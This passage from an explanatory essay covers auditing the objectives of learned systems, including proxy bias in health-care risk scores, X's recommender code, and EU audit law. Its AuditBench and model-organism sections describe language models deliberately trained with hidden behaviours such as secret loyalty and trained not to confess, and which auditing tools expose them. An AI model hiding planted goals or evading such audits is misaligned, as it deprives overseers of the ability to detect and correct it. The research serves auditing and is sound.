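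This is very good evidence that the objective caused most of the disparity. The case also meets the third condition for antisocial objective-pursuit, since ranking sick black patients lower made the cost predictions more accurate. Unlike in the policing example, more accurate records would not have helped. The evidence on harm is less complete, because the figures count illnesses and places in a programme but don't measure how much sicker anyone became for lack of a place.

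Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but their review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients had been picked at random among those with similar scores.

An auditor might try an easier experiment and remove an input instead of changing the target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why the result can mislead. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, yet the police are more likely to arrest them again. Adding addresses to a model therefore improves its forecast of arrests but can worsen its forecast of crime.

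Let $Y$ be the true outcome, such as crime. Let $\hat Y_X$ be a prediction of the proxy from the inputs $X$, and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ a prediction that also uses the address, $Z$. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\big]\ \ge\ -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)\big].$$

If the fuller prediction tends to rise as crime falls among people with the same $X$, the right-hand side is positive and the address makes the forecast of crime worse. An auditor who removes the address and sees the harm shrink therefore hasn't shown that the address was at fault. The address did damage because the model was trained to predict arrests. Nobody observes the true crimes, so the researchers had to simulate them in their test, and this problem limits any audit of a proxy. Researchers in the health-care study could check their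 proxy only because the hospital had recorded patients' illnesses.

Choosing a better target may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for spotting a distorted target and applies it to this health-care case with only 1,024 patients.

### What X's published code could show

Outsiders rarely see a large platform's code. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code. X is an exception, because it published much of its recommender code in 2023 and a major update in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined this code, which is about 615,000 lines long.

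They worked backwards from the For You feed, tracing the inputs of each component that affected it until those inputs either ended in the published code or led to something X had left out. They also checked that the live feed could reach each component, because the release still contains 2023 code that no longer runs, including 36 references to settings that the release no longer defines. Without this check, they would have reported mechanisms that X had stopped using.

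The code reveals the general form of the ranking. X collects about 1,700 candidate posts for a user, drops those older than 48 hours, and predicts how likely she is to like each one, reply to it, repost it and so on. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight X gives that reaction, then

$$\text{score}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k\Big)\times m_1\times m_2\times\cdots,$$

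where each $m$ is an adjustment. By default, for example, X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, which leaves 56 per cent of the original score.

The release lists 30 weights but sets them all to zero, because X supplies the real values from an unpublished configuration. Without those values, nobody can tell what the system rewards. Suppose an angry post has a 4 per cent chance of a reply and a 5 per cent chance of a like, while a pleasant post has a 1 per cent chance of a reply and a 30 per cent chance of a like. If replies and likes count equally, the pleasant post scores higher, at 0.31 to 0.09. According to an analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite, X's documentation in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, the angry post scores higher, at 1.13 to 0.57.

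The missing weights are one of 13 places where the trace ended. Two others are the prediction model itself and Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality by criteria that aren't in the release. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for measurement. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts the comment, but they couldn't rule out that unpublished services use the label.

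Researchers could establish more about the paid blue badge. In the 2023 code, X multiplied the scores of badge holders' posts by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer run in the 2025 version, but the prediction model still receives the author's badge status. To find out whether the badge raises a post's score, researchers would need X to do counterfactual probing internally, by scoring pairs of posts that differ only in the author's badge.

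Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even a complete and genuine release would show only which reactions X rewards. Finding out whether rewarding replies makes the feed angrier would take an experiment with different weights.

### Searching a language model for a planted behaviour

An auditor cannot request a language model's objective as a list of 30 weights. The developers know what they rewarded, but the model may have learned something else, and nobody can tell what by reading its billions of parameters. To test whether auditors could detect such a difference, researchers deliberately train a model to behave badly and see which auditors find the behaviour.

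For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each one by training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised confessions directly.

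The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, varied by a helper model | 58.0% |
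| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internal activity. Having the model write the user's next message can reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. This technique comes from Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which teams looked for an objective the company had deliberately hidden in a model. The technique was much more useful when a helper model supplied many different prompts. Without those prompts, it and the two similar techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

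Five tools that did use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the auditor, which might underuse the tool, mistake noise for evidence or fail to guess correctly from a good clue.

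These success rates may be too optimistic for an audit of a deployed system, partly because ten guesses is a generous allowance. The best tool found the behaviour in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training against confession. A chatbot whose reward taught it to obstruct customers wouldn't have read documents describing its own misconduct, so the lower figures are probably a better guide. Finding the behaviour also doesn't reveal why the model has it, which the researchers knew because they had planted the behaviour themselves.

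The way researchers plant a behaviour in a model can also affect which tools seem to work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The training had reduced the models' chat quality to 86 per cent of the original model's and changed their written reasoning enough that a classifier could easily tell it from the original's.

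Wang and colleagues restored much of the models' lost ability by retraining them with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another instead of copying an answer. They then retested nine tools, including the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. Its success also correlated with general ability in a second set of 19 models from another group.

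Tests on damaged models may therefore make some internal tools look less effective than they are. But the evidence is a correlation in small models, and the gentler training could have made the hidden rule easier to read for some other reason. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing program again did better on the models that had stayed closer to the original. An auditor who finds nothing with an internal tool should first check that the tool can find a known fault in a similar, undamaged model.

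### Changing a model's internal features

Reading a model's activity can show that it represents something, such as a customer's gullibility, without showing that this affects what the model does. Changing the activity is a better test of that effect. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme.

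To find relevant features, the researchers had the model answer 140 questionnaire items, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They picked three features that were much more active in the manipulative answers. These features were labeled manipulation and control, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences. The researchers then amplified all three while the model answered new questions without playing a character.

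On 12 short scenarios scored from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst conduct, the average rose from 1.38 to 2.15. The model's score rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's mistake for its own advantage, and from 2 to 3.6 for letting a profitable misunderstanding continue. But it still refused to let a colleague take the blame or to hide a defect from a car buyer, and its answers didn't change in a separate game about lying to another player. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms.

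The evidence for exploitation is reasonably good, but the reported effect size of 10.62 standard deviations is misleading. It is large because five repeated runs of the same model barely differed. The actual change was less than one point on a five-point scale.

The evidence about deception is much weaker. Only two of the 12 scenarios tested it, and the lying game may have been unable to detect a change. Answers in the game stayed the same even when the researchers told the model to be Machiavellian, an instruction that raised its average on the 12 scenarios to 4.83. The game therefore can't show that amplifying three features has no effect on deception.

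Another result suggests that the intervention was less precise than the features' labels imply. When the researchers suppressed the three features, which should have made the model kinder, it endorsed harmful acts in 40 per cent of the moral dilemmas where harm served little purpose, up from 20 per cent. Amplifying the features raised the rate to 48 per cent. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Amplifying three randomly chosen features by the same amount would help to check this.

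Feature labels can also mislead. The researchers chose three other features by searching for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian". Amplifying these changed how the model described itself in a questionnaire, but not how it acted in the 12 scenarios. So an auditor who finds an active feature labelled "manipulation" in a customer-service chatbot still has to show that suppressing it changes how the chatbot treats customers.

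If the deception tests were sound, this experiment would prove that raising exploitation needn't raise deception in Llama 3.3, and refute any claim that the two always rise together. It couldn't show that they are separate in other models, or even in this one after different training. A general claim would require experiments on several model families and a deception test that detects models known to deceive.

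Even so, an auditor has good reason to test for exploitation and deception separately. The telephone page exploits people without telling them anything false, while the "Finish" button deceives them. A chatbot that passes every honesty test may still exploit its most patient customers by sending them to a twenty-minute queue.

### Who can demand access

The subscription company can inspect its own model, but an outsider usually needs a legal right to do so. The most developed such right is in the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission receives the report. The Commission can also require them to explain the design and logic of their recommenders. Researchers vetted by regulators can request unpublished data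 to study risks to society. The Act doesn't mention source code in this context, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that nothing in it excludes code. Their 13 gaps could serve as a list of things to request.

The yearly audits have so far been a poor way to examine what a learned system does. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024, to see how auditors had checked the rules on recommender transparency, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. Different auditors tested the same rule in different ways, and their tests of AI systems had little technical depth.

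This is partly because the auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They read policies, interviewed managers, watched procedures and checked that controls existed on the day of the audit. That works for an approval process that stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender's behaviour depends on the user and can change with every retraining. The law also doesn't specify how much evidence an auditor needs.

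A platform's own explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who accepted such explanations would be checking the company's claims against its other claims. Solarova and colleagues also warn that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they examine.

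They recommend adding tests with simulated users. This would be a clear improvement, since auditors would see what the system does instead of what its managers say about it. But the tests can't reveal the weights missing from X's code, so auditors should also request the objective and records of what happened to real users.

Enforcement has not yet filled the gap. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches involving its paid badge, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned how X ranks posts, so the case isn't an example of a regulator tracing a harm to a learned objective.

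Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model and to request the access it needs to do so, including to source code. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or ranks job candidates, cover more of the decisions in which a narrow objective can hurt people, but the EU has postponed those duties.

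American rules are narrower. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. This can reveal a disparity, but the auditor doesn't have to find out what the tool's training rewarded.

A company that knows a test in advance can improve its result without treating other users any better. An independent auditor with access to the model, its training data and users' outcomes can choose new cases and change the objective to see whether the harm goes away. The subscription company would have to give the auditor its records of past cancellations and the code that awards the point on day 30, and let the auditor retrain the model.
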